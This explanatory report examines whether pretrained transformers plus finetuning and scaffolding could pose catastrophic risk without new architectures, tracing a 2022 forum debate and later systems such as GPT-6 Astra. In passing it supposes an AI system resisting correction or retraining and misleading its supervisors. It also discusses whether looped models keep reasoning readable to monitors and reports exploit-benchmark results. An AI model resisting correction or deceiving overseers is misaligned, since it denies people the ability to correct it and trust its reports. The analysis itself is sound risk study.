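# Can Foundation Models with Finetuning and Scaffolding Pose Catastrophic Risk without New Architectures?

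## What does the question ask?

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on broad data, mostly text, and then adapts to many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on foundation models. Their developers use much the same method. They train a network to predict text, train it further on examples and rewards, and surround it with ordinary software that supplies instructions, tools and memory. People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether this method can produce a system able to cause a catastrophe. Some think it never will, however far developers push it, and that real danger would require a different kind of AI. Others think it can, or that it already has.

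The dispute took shape around GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* described it as the largest neural network anyone had trained, by more than a factor of ten, and reported that performance kept improving with size beyond the point where many people had expected the gains to stop. This suggested that a still larger model with a few additions might pose a catastrophic risk. A sceptical post, *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, found this idea "in the water" among AI safety researchers, though its author had not seen anyone defend it in detail. The post reported a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that a future GPT plus "a few other things" could threaten human existence. It doubted this, but granted that such a model could become one component of a dangerous system.

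### How a language model works

One small task will do to show the whole method. How many days after 14 March is 2 June? (The answer is 80.)

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, units that are usually a word or part of one. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the network, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the network gave it based on the preceding tokens. With natural logarithms, −log p is about 0.1 when the network gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gives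 a probability of 0.01.

The training text includes timetables, homework and diaries, and a network predicts them better if its weights capture something about the lengths of months, even though nothing in the procedure is specific to calendars. Pretraining produces a base model. Given the question about 14 March, a base model may well continue with "80". It may also continue with another question about dates, because such questions often appear in lists on the web.

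The network is a transformer, a stack of layers that use an operation called attention to combine information across tokens. Each token enters as a vector, which is a list of numbers. From these vectors, each layer computes a query, a key and a value for every position. It scores the match between the query at position i and the key at an earlier position j by taking their dot product and dividing by a constant. This score determines how much of the value at j flows to i, and a normalising step makes the shares add up to one. In the example, this lets the position after the question mark draw on "14", "March" and "June" at once. Each layer then processes every position separately, and the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token.

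One run through the layers is called a forward pass. The surrounding software picks a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A standard transformer has the same number of layers for every token, easy or hard. It can therefore produce "80" immediately only if its weights already store something close to the answer or if it can complete the sum within one pass.

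Finetuning trains a pretrained model further, which changes its weights. In the simplest form, imitation, people write good answers to sample questions and the developer continues next-token training on those answers. The model then tends to answer the question about dates, where the base model might have extended the list.

In training on human feedback, the language model writes two answers and a person picks the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to fit a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is usually modelled as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so a wider gap in scores means a more predictable choice. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. But people reward what looks right to them, so a rater who does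 not count the days may prefer a fluent, confident "79" to a clumsy but correct "80".

For some tasks a developer doesn't need a rater. A few lines of code can work out that the answer is 80, compare each of the model's attempts with it, and pass a score of one or zero to the training procedure, which makes the successful attempts more likely. This also works for mathematics problems with known answers and software with automatic tests. Nobody needs to demonstrate a method, and the score depends only on whether the attempt worked, not on what a person would have written. So "it just predicts human text" accurately describes how a base model was made, but it is incomplete as a description of a model that has also been trained this way.

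Prompting changes the model's input but not its weights. If asked to go month by month, the model may write that 17 days remain in March, that April adds 30 and May 31, and that June adds 2, before it gives the total. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Each token requires another forward pass, and later passes can use the earlier tokens as input, so the model can use more computation on a problem by writing more.

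Scaffolding is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated calls or copies of itself, again without changing the weights. *Scaffolded LLMs*, an essay on the less obvious risks of such systems, applies the term to everything from a wrapper that adds "think step by step" to agents that keep their own task lists. For the question about dates, the software might add a note to the prompt that the model can write a line of code. When the model writes one that subtracts the two dates, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's next input. If the task is to plan a building job between 14 March and 2 June, the software can keep a list of tasks in a file, call the model once for each, return error messages when something fails, and continue for hours. In current usage, an agent is a model inside a loop of this sort.

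The present recipe, then, is a pretrained transformer plus finetuning, prompting and scaffolding, at any scale.

Owen Cotton-Barratt gave an early account of how these parts fit together in a 2023 essay, "On the future of language models". He considered scaffolding and finetuning the two main ways to get more out of a base model, and he used "foundation model" for the base model alone. He compared finetuning to on-the-job training and scaffolding to a good management structure. He expected developers to combine them, partly because he thought a network trained to imitate human writing was unlikely to be ideally suited to working inside a scaffold.

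Cotton-Barratt also argued that base models' improvement should slow near human performance because they imitate human writing, but that finetuning and scaffolding both offered possible routes well past that level. If he is right, the limits of text prediction alone cannot tell us what a finetuned and scaffolded model can do. He thought it was safer for a system's ability to pursue goals to come from scaffolding, where people can read the plans passed between the parts, than from finetuning, which puts that ability in the weights, where it is much harder to inspect. *Scaffolded LLMs* raises the concern that the same separation into parts that helps people inspect a system might also help a rogue system modify itself.

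### What counts as a catastrophe

Developers have had to put numbers on catastrophic risk because their safety policies tie precautions to the harms a model might cause. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used similar figures for catastrophic risk but counted only harm that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

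Thresholds of this kind fit an epidemic or an attack on a power grid, but they fit less well if people lose the ability to correct or switch off the systems that run their institutions, because the worst damage might come long after anyone could prevent it. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that in 2022 offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI, named two dangers of this second kind. AI systems might pursue power in unintended ways until humans had lost most of their influence over the future, or a small group with an edge in AI might gain enormous power and misuse it. In this report, catastrophic risk therefore means a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, damage to a whole society, or lasting loss of human control. Fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs can be serious without reaching that scale.

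A language model could contribute to catastrophic harm by three routes. First, people could misuse it, for instance to make a biological weapon. The relevant measure here is uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing the harmful task beyond what other tools allow. Second, a system could pursue goals that nobody meant it to have, and resist correction. Third, models could speed up AI research and so bring forward a more dangerous kind of AI, even if they never did great harm themselves. Even if danger requires a new architecture, then, current models might add to the risk by helping to invent it.

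These routes require different things of an AI system. A model can help someone make a weapon even if it has no goals and is very bad at most human jobs. A system that takes control from people who are trying to stop it presumably needs much more.

### The exchange of 2022

In autumn 2022, a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum with a long history of discussing the dangers of AI, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not arrive in its readers' lifetimes. The post used the Future Fund's definition of AGI, under which some computer program can do any job a human can do for $25 an hour or less. It put the chance of AGI within 50 years below 10 per cent, and the chance of it taking more than 500 years above 25 per cent. The main reason was that AGI required new mathematical insights, whose timing nobody can plan. The contributor thought forum members expected AGI soon because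 they wanted to see it. The post also listed six weaknesses of GPT-3, including the lack of any memory outside the prompt, and dismissed prompt engineering as a brittle workaround for all of them.

One reply, which its writer described as off the top of the head, went through the list point by point. The writer agreed that a little tweaking and scaling would not turn GPT-3 into AGI, but thought that a scaled-up InstructGPT, the variant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had finetuned on human feedback, could be "transformative and scary". GPT-3 was by then two years old, so its failures were weak evidence about its successors. For several of the weaknesses, the writer also asked why a system would need the missing ability in order to be dangerous, which the post had not addressed.

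The same writer did not think that GPT was dangerous by itself, and thought that GPT with scaffolding was unlikely to be. The writer accepted that someone could make a principled case that foundation models with finetuning, prompting and scaffolding are safe, perhaps for the next 50 years, but objected that the post had offered only a list of doubtful claims and some scorn for prompt engineering.

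The post's author replied that an advanced GPT might well be transformative, and that the doubts were about AGI, which goes much further. This narrowed the disagreement considerably, but it also conceded more than the author seems to have noticed, because a forecast about AGI is only indirectly a forecast about danger. Helping with one catastrophic task takes far less capability than doing every job for $25 an hour. The author did notice a related flaw in the definition of AGI, which assumes a system that tries to get the work right. A machine with human-level reasoning but no concern for correctness would fail the test and could still be dangerous.

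### Three claims that people run together

According to the reply, GPT with scaffolding is unlikely to be dangerous, but a larger, finetuned model of the same kind could be scary. These remarks are compatible if "GPT" meant roughly the models of 2022 and the second remark was about what the same method might produce later. The wording doesn't make clear whether that was the intended meaning, and much of the wider argument has the same ambiguity.

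People who discuss this risk may be answering any of three questions. The first is whether some existing system, with the best finetuning and scaffolding anyone can give it, could contribute to a catastrophe. Tests and incidents bear directly on this question, and the answer can change with the next release. The second is whether a pretrained transformer with finetuning and scaffolding could be dangerous at some scale, with some data and some training. The third is whether this approach will produce a dangerous system within a stated period, such as by 2030 or within 50 years.

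If a present model is dangerous, the recipe can produce dangerous models, because it produced that one. But we cannot conclude from even a hundred safe models that the recipe is safe at every scale. That conclusion requires an argument about limits that larger models and better training will not remove.

Claims about what will happen within a given period depend partly on matters that have little to do with neural networks. A recipe might be capable of producing a dangerous model and still not do so for decades, because chips or data run short or governments forbid the training. Developers might also abandon the recipe for something better. The claim "foundation models will cause no catastrophe in the next 50 years" could then be true even if the replacement causes one in year twelve.

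## What counts as a new architecture?

Sceptics predict that foundation models won't pose catastrophic risk without a new architecture, but whether they are right can depend on what counts as new. Suppose that a system released in 2027 helps someone start an epidemic, and that its network differs from GPT-3's mainly because it runs its layers twice. The sceptics' forecast was correct if this change counts as a new architecture, and wrong if it counts as a small modification.

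In machine learning, "architecture" usually means which operations a neural network contains and how they connect. People arguing about risk often use the word more broadly, to cover anything that separates a better system from GPT-3, including new training methods and new software around the model.

### Changes to the network

In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared GPT-2 (2019) with DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025) and remarked on how similar their structures still were. He asked whether the field had seen groundbreaking changes or was only polishing the same foundations.

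The most widespread change is the mixture of experts. Each layer has many versions, called experts, of the component that processes each token separately after attention, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion weights but uses only 22 billion per token, according to *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025). Using only some of the weights greatly reduces the computation needed to run a large model.

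According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses a mixture of experts. Google's Gemma 4, if it counts as one of these models, is a partial exception because it came out in April 2026 in versions with and without experts, as Raschka notes in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*. If a mixture of experts is a new architecture, most of the field has already adopted one.

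Developers have also changed the attention mechanism. In full attention, the network compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. DeepSeek's sparse attention makes only some of these comparisons, and Zhipu AI adopted it for GLM-5 in February 2026, as ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* describes. Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, which the layer updates at every token. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear use three linear-attention layers for each layer of full attention. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, covered in the newsletter issue *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*, mixes transformer layers with Mamba-2 layers, which also keep a running summary.

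These hybrids are arguably new, since a layer with a running summary works differently from anything in GPT-3, but developers build them mostly to reduce costs. *LLM Architecture Evolution* lists Kimi Linear as matching the performance of a version with full attention, and records that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, went back from linear to full attention for its M2 model. If developers can swap a component in and out like this, it is hard to see how catastrophic risk could depend on it.

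### Looped transformers

The looped transformer drew the most attention of any architectural change in 2026. It passes its internal state through the same layers more than once. Raschka explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small 22-layer open-weight model from July 2026.

In an ordinary 22-layer model, the vectors for the question about 14 March and 2 June pass through layers 1 to 22 once, and the network turns the result into probabilities for the next token. In Nanbeige, the vectors that leave layer 22 go back through all 22 layers before the network produces its probabilities. The second pass uses the same weights as the first, so the model has 44 layer applications but only 22 sets of weights. Because the second pass starts from vectors that the first has already changed, it can compute something new. For instance, the first pass might bring together the lengths of the months, and the second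 might add them.

Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the loop as hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ), where h is the set of vectors, F is the shared stack and r counts the passes. With L layers and R passes, the effective depth is L × R, here 22 × 2 = 44. They trace the idea to early examples such as the Universal Transformer, which Raschka dates to 2018, before GPT-3. Looping could still be new to the largest commercial models.

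Looping reduces the number of weights but saves little computation. Raschka points out that 44 layer applications take about as much computation as 44 separate layers. They also need as much memory to store the attention keys and values of earlier tokens for reuse. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that two passes gave the best trade-off. More passes brought only marginal gains, slowed training substantially and made it less stable.

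A looped model, which runs the same layers more than once, is not equivalent to a model with that many separate layers, according to *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026). Le and colleagues describe an experiment that compared 12 layers run twice with 24 separate layers, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems, averaging 34.3 against 29.3, but was worse at predicting text. Raschka summarises another experiment, in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed the amount of information the model memorised. Looping seems to help a model use the information it has stored without increasing how much it can store.

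Raschka reports a September 2026 comparison, SMELT, that matched looped and ordinary models for computation per token, total weights and memory. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation to reach the same prediction error. That saving would be useful to a developer, but it is far smaller than the improvement from GPT-3 to its successors.

The word "recurrent" can be confusing here because it also describes an older kind of network. A recurrent neural network reads a text one token at a time and updates a hidden state by a rule of the form sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), where t counts tokens. In the looped transformer, r counts passes over the same token. The older network carries its state from token to token, so a chain of unwritten computation can grow as long as the text. In the looped transformer, the chain stops after R passes, when the model writes a token,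 and later tokens can use the earlier positions only through attention, as in any transformer. The loop gives the model more computation for each token, but the model still has to write out intermediate steps if a problem needs more than that.

Some researchers are bringing back the older kind of recurrence. Raschka describes the Full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, which combines the network's final internal state for one token with the next token's input. A sceptic could more fairly call this new, because it gives the model a second channel for passing information from token to token, alongside the written text. The experiment published so far used a base model with only a billion weights.

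### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Shortly before, the technology news site The Information described a "new looping reasoning architecture" in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026). According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay written the day after the story broke, The Information compared OpenAI's approach to a 2025 research model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues that repeats a block of four layers. Much of the alarm was about whether people could still read the model's reasoning.

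OpenAI's replies came close to confirming looping but did not do so plainly. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reported that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which would imply some use. But Raschka reproduces a statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that doesn't mention loops. Pachocki wrote that the depth of the computation graph for Astra and OpenAI's other current frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that the network must perform in sequence before it produces a token. Raschka noted that twice as many ordinary layers would fit the remark equally well. On 9 September he considered looping highly likely but officially unconfirmed.

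OpenAI's own publications from that week don't settle the matter. The data and training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers reinforcement learning but not the design of the network. In a later section on why Astra has more control over its chain of thought than earlier models, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes are not the reason. This leaves open whether the architecture changed, and how. Neither the *Safety overview* (2026) from release day nor the essay Pachocki published three days later mentions looping.

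*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra makes three or four passes through a fairly shallow stack of layers, and concludes that it remains within the current paradigm, in which a model must write out its reasoning to solve complex tasks. The essay also quotes a worry from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that OpenAI might have set the number of passes low and could easily raise it. Geiping's model, which has 3.5 billion weights, trained with an average of 32 passes and could run with 64. Later looped models have used fewer. ByteDance's Ouro uses four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-weight model from July 2026, uses two. Nobody outside the companies knows whether many passes would be worthwhile at Astra's scale.

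Looping probably doesn't explain much of what Astra can do. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, Astra scored 99.9 per cent, while OpenAI's previous model scored 7.8. Raschka attributes Astra's success mainly to better training methods and data, and elsewhere he calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak". On its *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Both accounts emphasise training, but an outsider's judgement and a company's announcement are not strong evidence. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without the loop.

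### Changes to training and software

The training is more plausibly new than anything in the network. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 an OpenAI project called RLSlow gave its researchers confidence that they could scale up the training of reasoning models. Reinforcement learning allowed pretrained models to form their own chains of thought. GPT-3 had no such training when OpenAI released it in 2020, so a sceptic who had only that model in mind can fairly say that something important has been added since.

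This is much harder to say about the claim as people debated it. Finetuning was part of the argument in 2022, and InstructGPT, which the reply to the sceptical post named, already relied on reinforcement learning. Later training used far more reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct results. Reasoning training gives the sceptical post little support, whether or not it was one of the new insights that the post thought AGI required. If it was, it took less than a year to arrive and worked on the existing kind of network. If it wasn't, models improved enormously without a new insight.

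The software around a model is the weakest candidate for a new architecture, since the sceptic's thesis covers models "however scaffolded". It has also become hard to separate from training. Raschka explains how a developer can train a model to operate a computer. The software gives the model a task and a screenshot, the model outputs a click or a keystroke, and the software carries it out and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the attempt succeeds or fails, and the result serves as the reward. The model learns to work inside its scaffold, but the loop that connects them is still ordinary code.

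### A narrow and a broad reading

On a narrow reading, the old architecture is only the standard transformer, in which every token passes once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights and full attention, and there are no mixture-of-experts layers. This reading is precise and suits mathematical results about what such a network can compute, but it is a poor basis for reassurance. Qwen3, GLM-5, Nemotron and Nanbeige all fall outside it, and GPT-3 would fail the strictest version because OpenAI alternated full and sparse attention in its layers. The first system to prove dangerous will almost certainly differ from the standard design somewhere, so a sceptic could always say afterwards that it had a new architecture. No catastrophe would then refute the claim that catastrophic risk requires a new architecture, and the claim would not help to prevent one, because developers make changes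 of this size between one release and the next.

On a broad reading, any pretrained network that developers adapt by finetuning, prompting and scaffolding belongs to the current approach. A sceptic then can't call a system a new architecture just because a detail of its attention layers has changed. But the broad reading also makes it too easy to argue that no new architecture was needed. Pachocki describes new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling", and someone who shares this view could count almost any invention as part of the current approach and then claim that the approach had been sufficient.

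To be fair to both sides, the broad reading must state in advance what would fall outside the recipe. A system that learned from scratch by trial and error, with no pretraining on broad data, would be outside it, as would one whose weights kept changing as it worked, which is the goal of continual learning research. So would a system that no longer relied primarily on text to reason. Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, has proposed that an AI still relies primarily on text if no chain of more than 100,000 successive operations bypasses readable words. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites his estimate that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 such operations. A network of GPT-3's depth would therefore reach the limit after about 250 loops, or after about 250 tokens if it instead passed its final state from each token to the next, as the Full-bandwidth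 transformer does.

Geoffrey Irving, also quoted in the essay, objects that a limit this high is worthless as a safety guarantee, because a circuit can do a great deal in far fewer steps. He may well be right, and a model inside the recipe could be dangerous without exceeding the limit. But a boundary between kinds of system has to stay fixed as new models come out, even if it doesn't guarantee that the systems inside it are safe.

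From here on, "the present recipe" has the broad meaning with these three exits, and "transformer" includes mixtures of experts, hybrids and looped models. Arguments that apply only to the standard design are labeled as such. GPT-6 Astra fits this recipe whether or not The Information was right about its loops. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, but if Astra reached 100,000 operations while staying within a factor of two of GPT-4, then GPT-4 would have needed at least 50,000, about 125 times as many as GPT-3.

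## Which weaknesses of GPT-3 were repaired without a new architecture?

The sceptical post of 2022 listed six "structural deficiencies" of GPT-3, ranked from most to least important. Its author (hereafter "the sceptic") thought they needed a deeper fix than clever prompts. The lack of memory, for instance, "should be solved at the architecture level". The sceptic added that theories about how to repair the deficiencies weren't worth much until someone wrote the code. A commenter predicted that the passage would age very poorly and proposed revisiting it in 2025.

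People have since written the code. The repairs mostly changed the training of the models or the software around them.

| Weakness of GPT-3 in the 2022 list | Main repair | What developers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference to whether its statements are correct | Human feedback, then rewards for answers that software can check | Training |
| No extra computation for harder prompts | Trained chains of thought | Training |
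| No memory outside the current prompt | Much longer prompts, notes, searchable records | Software and training, with some changes to the network |
| No use of outside resources, such as a text file or a calculator | Tool calls in a loop | Software and training |
| No thinking except while processing a prompt | Timers and events that start the model | Software |
| No knowledge of being a machine-learning model | A line in the prompt, training on facts about the model | Training and software |

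### Correct answers and harder problems

The sceptic's main complaint was that GPT-3 was trained only to produce a realistic continuation. If most web pages that discuss a question repeat the same mistake, next-token training makes the model more likely to repeat it too. Human feedback helped, though it also rewards answers that merely look right. In subjects where a program can check answers, rewarding the correct ones helped more. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems. It scored 63.4 on HealthBench Professional, where another model grades answers to medical questions. The HealthBench score isn't a percentage of correct answers, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the view that models improved most where answers are easy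 to check.

Software can also add a check on a model's work. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a feature in which the user sets a goal, such as raising a web page's performance score to 90. Each time the model is about to stop, a second model judges whether the result meets the goal. If it doesn't, the second model sends the first back to work, up to a limit on attempts.

Reliability is still the weakest part of this repair. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying in 2023 that his Tesla seemed able to do everything involved in driving but still had a long way to go in reliability. He thought language models might be in a similar position. Models have improved a great deal since then, but users still can't assume that a fluent answer is true.

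The 2022 reply pointed out that a prompt could already make InstructGPT use extra computation on hard questions, by reasoning step by step, and answer easy ones directly. The sceptic objected that the network still made one forward pass per token, although some tokens might need more computation than others. Every token still gets the same number of passes, even in a looped transformer if that number is fixed.

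But a model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, as when it counts the days between 14 March and 2 June. Reinforcement learning has since trained models to do this without being asked, and to write more steps for harder problems. Users can also adjust how much a model reasons. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software describes an effort setting for this, and recommends a low level for simple jobs such as listing files. The total computation can therefore vary from problem to problem, although the computation per token is still fixed.

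### Running code, reading the error, trying again

The claim that GPT-3 couldn't use outside resources was already doubtful when the post appeared. The critic linked to a demonstration in which InstructGPT, given a suitable prompt, called Python. The sceptic thought this was "pretty cool" but still far behind what humans do, because the model couldn't run code, get an error, look it up on Google and adjust the code. The sceptic didn't see how a network that makes one pass per output token could do this, and thought that even if it could, it would be an abuse of prompt engineering to cover up an inadequate architecture.

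Tool use fits the existing architecture because the software runs the tools and waits for the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent does this. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, which is text in an agreed format. If it requests a call, the software carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The network continues from an error message as it would from any other text, and it still makes one pass per output token.

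Anthropic gives a worked example in which a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts.

1. The model requests the command that runs the tests. The software runs it and returns three failures.
2. The model requests the contents of auth.ts and of the test file, and the software adds both to the prompt.
3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and another run of the tests. All three pass.
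4. The model writes a short report with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

If the edit had failed, the new error would have entered the prompt in the same way and the loop would have continued. Looking up an error online is another tool call, and Bolin lists web search among Codex's tools. When a person or a rule blocks a tool call, the software likewise returns the rejection as the result, and according to Anthropic the model typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

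Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user, and each new prompt contains all of the previous one. If each step adds k tokens, the prompts for n steps contain k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1)/2 tokens. With 1,000 tokens per step and 100 steps, that comes to about 5 million, although only 100,000 of them are new. Providers avoid most of the repeated work, without changing the network's architecture, by storing the computation for the part of the prompt that hasn't changed. The computation needed to run the model then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the job instead of its square.

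The basic idea was available in 2022. The online primer *Claude Code* compares Anthropic's coding agent to ReAct, a framework from that year by Yao and colleagues that alternates written reasoning with tool use. The software is not hard to write either. Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that a person can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a file listing the tasks.

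The models inside the loop still needed to improve. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, OpenAI lists scores of 57.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 37.3 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 19.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three can call tools and read errors, so their scores differ mostly because of how well they use the results.

### Memory beyond the prompt

GPT-3 could handle about 2,000 tokens at a time, and the critic assumed its immediate successors would handle about 8,000. By 2026 the best models could work with hundreds of thousands. OpenAI tests this ability by hiding eight similar items in a long conversation and asking the model for a particular one. On conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8 per cent.

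Of the six repairs, the longer context window most plausibly needed changes to the network. GPT-3 learned a separate vector for each position in its prompt and had none for positions past the limit. Most later open-weight models mark positions by rotating the query and key vectors, a method that developers can extend to longer texts, and some also use forms of attention that need fewer computing resources. A sceptic using the narrow reading of "architecture" could count this as a small point in the post's favour, small because the result is still a pretrained transformer.

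The critic had also suggested that a model could write summaries for itself. The sceptic called this an ugly hack and argued that the model could never recover its complete and correct hidden state from English text.

Whether that is right depends on which text the model gets. A transformer's internal vectors depend only on its weights and its input, so if the software supplies the full transcript, the network computes the same vectors again, apart from rounding. Codex relies on this. Bolin explains that Codex sends the entire conversation with every request so that OpenAI's servers don't need to keep any record between requests.

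The objection is stronger once the conversation no longer fits in the context window and a summary has to replace it. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost in this step, which developers call compaction. It advises keeping lasting rules in a file that the software inserts into every request. In Codex, compaction now produces an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. He doesn't explain whether the item contains text or something closer to the hidden state that the sceptic had in mind.

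With Astra, OpenAI introduced another way for a model to keep track of earlier work, at first as an experimental option. The model takes notes as it works and can search earlier parts of the conversation for details the notes left out, such as a test result. Osmani describes a cruder version in which an "amnesiac" agent starts afresh each time and reads a plan, a progress log and a list of rules from disk. These files are enough for the agent to continue a project from one day to the next, whether or not that counts as learning.

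### Starting without a user

The fifth complaint was that GPT-3 couldn't think unless it was processing a prompt. The critic granted this and asked why it mattered. The complaint is still literally true. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that an always-on agent spends most of its time asleep. When a message, a timer or a finished background job puts an event in an inbox, the software starts the model, which runs in the same loop as in any other agent. The software then saves a record of what happened, and the agent goes back to sleep.

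A user can tell Claude Code to check a piece of work every five minutes, or schedule an hourly search for new bug reports that runs with nobody present. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a similar OpenAI product called Dots, which are agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. Each has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling as an ordinary model, so OpenAI didn't need a new architecture to make an agent that starts work by itself.

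Better models did make the products more practical, which Anthropic attributes to improved judgement about when to consult the user and to falling costs. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, its Opus 5.5 cost 78 per cent less per solved task than Opus 5.

### Knowing what it is

The last item on the list, GPT-3's lack of information that it was a machine-learning model, was the easiest to repair. The critic suggested putting this fact in the prompt, and developers now do so routinely. They also train each model on questions about itself, and newer pretraining data includes a lot of writing about language models.

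Getting a model to describe its own abilities accurately is harder. An agent may promise to send a reminder when it has no way to send one. OpenAI says that in one evaluation Astra was a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe what it could do. On OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, the rate fell from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent, nearly the same ratio. That benchmark therefore probably measures claims about a model's own abilities, and it would be a mistake to read 4.2 per cent as Astra's general error rate.

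### Did danger ever depend on these abilities?

The critic also asked why a system would need the missing abilities to be dangerous, and for some of the six it's hard to see why it would. A person who wants a model's help with an attack will start each conversation and won't care whether the model knows what it is. Initiative and self-knowledge matter more for a system that acts against its operators' wishes. Such a system could hardly plan to avoid retraining without some idea that people can retrain it.

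The critic dismissed correctness too quickly by asking why a model had to care about "correct things" to transform the world. A model doesn't have to value the truth to do that, but it does have to get things right. Someone who follows a faulty laboratory procedure won't end up with a weapon, and a system with false beliefs about its surroundings will have trouble holding on to power. It doesn't have to be honest, though, and dishonesty can make a capable system more dangerous. The critic noted that models often represent things accurately without reporting them honestly. Such a model could plan well and mislead its supervisors.

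Memory is an intermediate case. The critic accepted that some tasks need more steps than fit in 8,000 tokens, but couldn't make a principled case that any of these tasks were necessary for "scary capabilities". Advice on one step of an attack fits easily, but an operation that lasts for months needs a person or a simple program to keep notes.

Tool use matters most. A model that only writes text can do harm only through people or programs that act on that text, whereas a model in a tool loop can act on computers directly. A hacker typically turns a software vulnerability into a working attack by running some code, seeing how it fails and changing it, which is very nearly the sequence that the sceptic thought GPT-3's successors might never manage. On ExploitBench, which tests this skill on known vulnerabilities, OpenAI reports 100 per cent for Astra without its production safeguards and 78.5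 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a further test built from recent vulnerabilities, Astra found and used two that were previously unknown. This skill is dangerous, though none of these results is a catastrophe. It depends on an ability that the sceptic ranked only fourth, but that ranking was about AGI, and a ranking by danger would have looked quite different.

### Arguing from a list of missing abilities

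Most of the sceptic's observations about GPT-3 were fair. Some still hold for its successors, which make a fixed number of passes per token and do nothing between prompts. Yet they solve long problems, and agents built on them work overnight. The sceptic used observations about the network to forecast what whole systems could do, but a system can do things that its network can't do alone.

The sceptic was also right that prompt engineering was brittle. A prompt could get InstructGPT to call Python, but producing models that repair large programs took a lot of training. The mistake was to conclude from the limits of prompting that the architecture was inadequate. This overlooked finetuning, which the critic had proposed for several of the six items.

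Later lists of weaknesses have also become partly outdated. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay from April 2025, bases its case partly on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles that were hard for models of the time. Astra has since scored 98.5 and 95.0 per cent on them. These scores don't answer the essay's other arguments, which include the cautious forecasts of many experts. But benchmarks are especially likely to become outdated as evidence of weakness, because they give developers a target.

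Expecting every gap to close also goes too far, because a weakness can shrink enormously without disappearing. *AGI in sight*, for example, points to the obstacles overcome in the previous five years and argues that none remain that would survive more than six months of effort. But developers have worked to reduce false statements since before ChatGPT existed, and their models still make them. Compaction still loses details after years of work.

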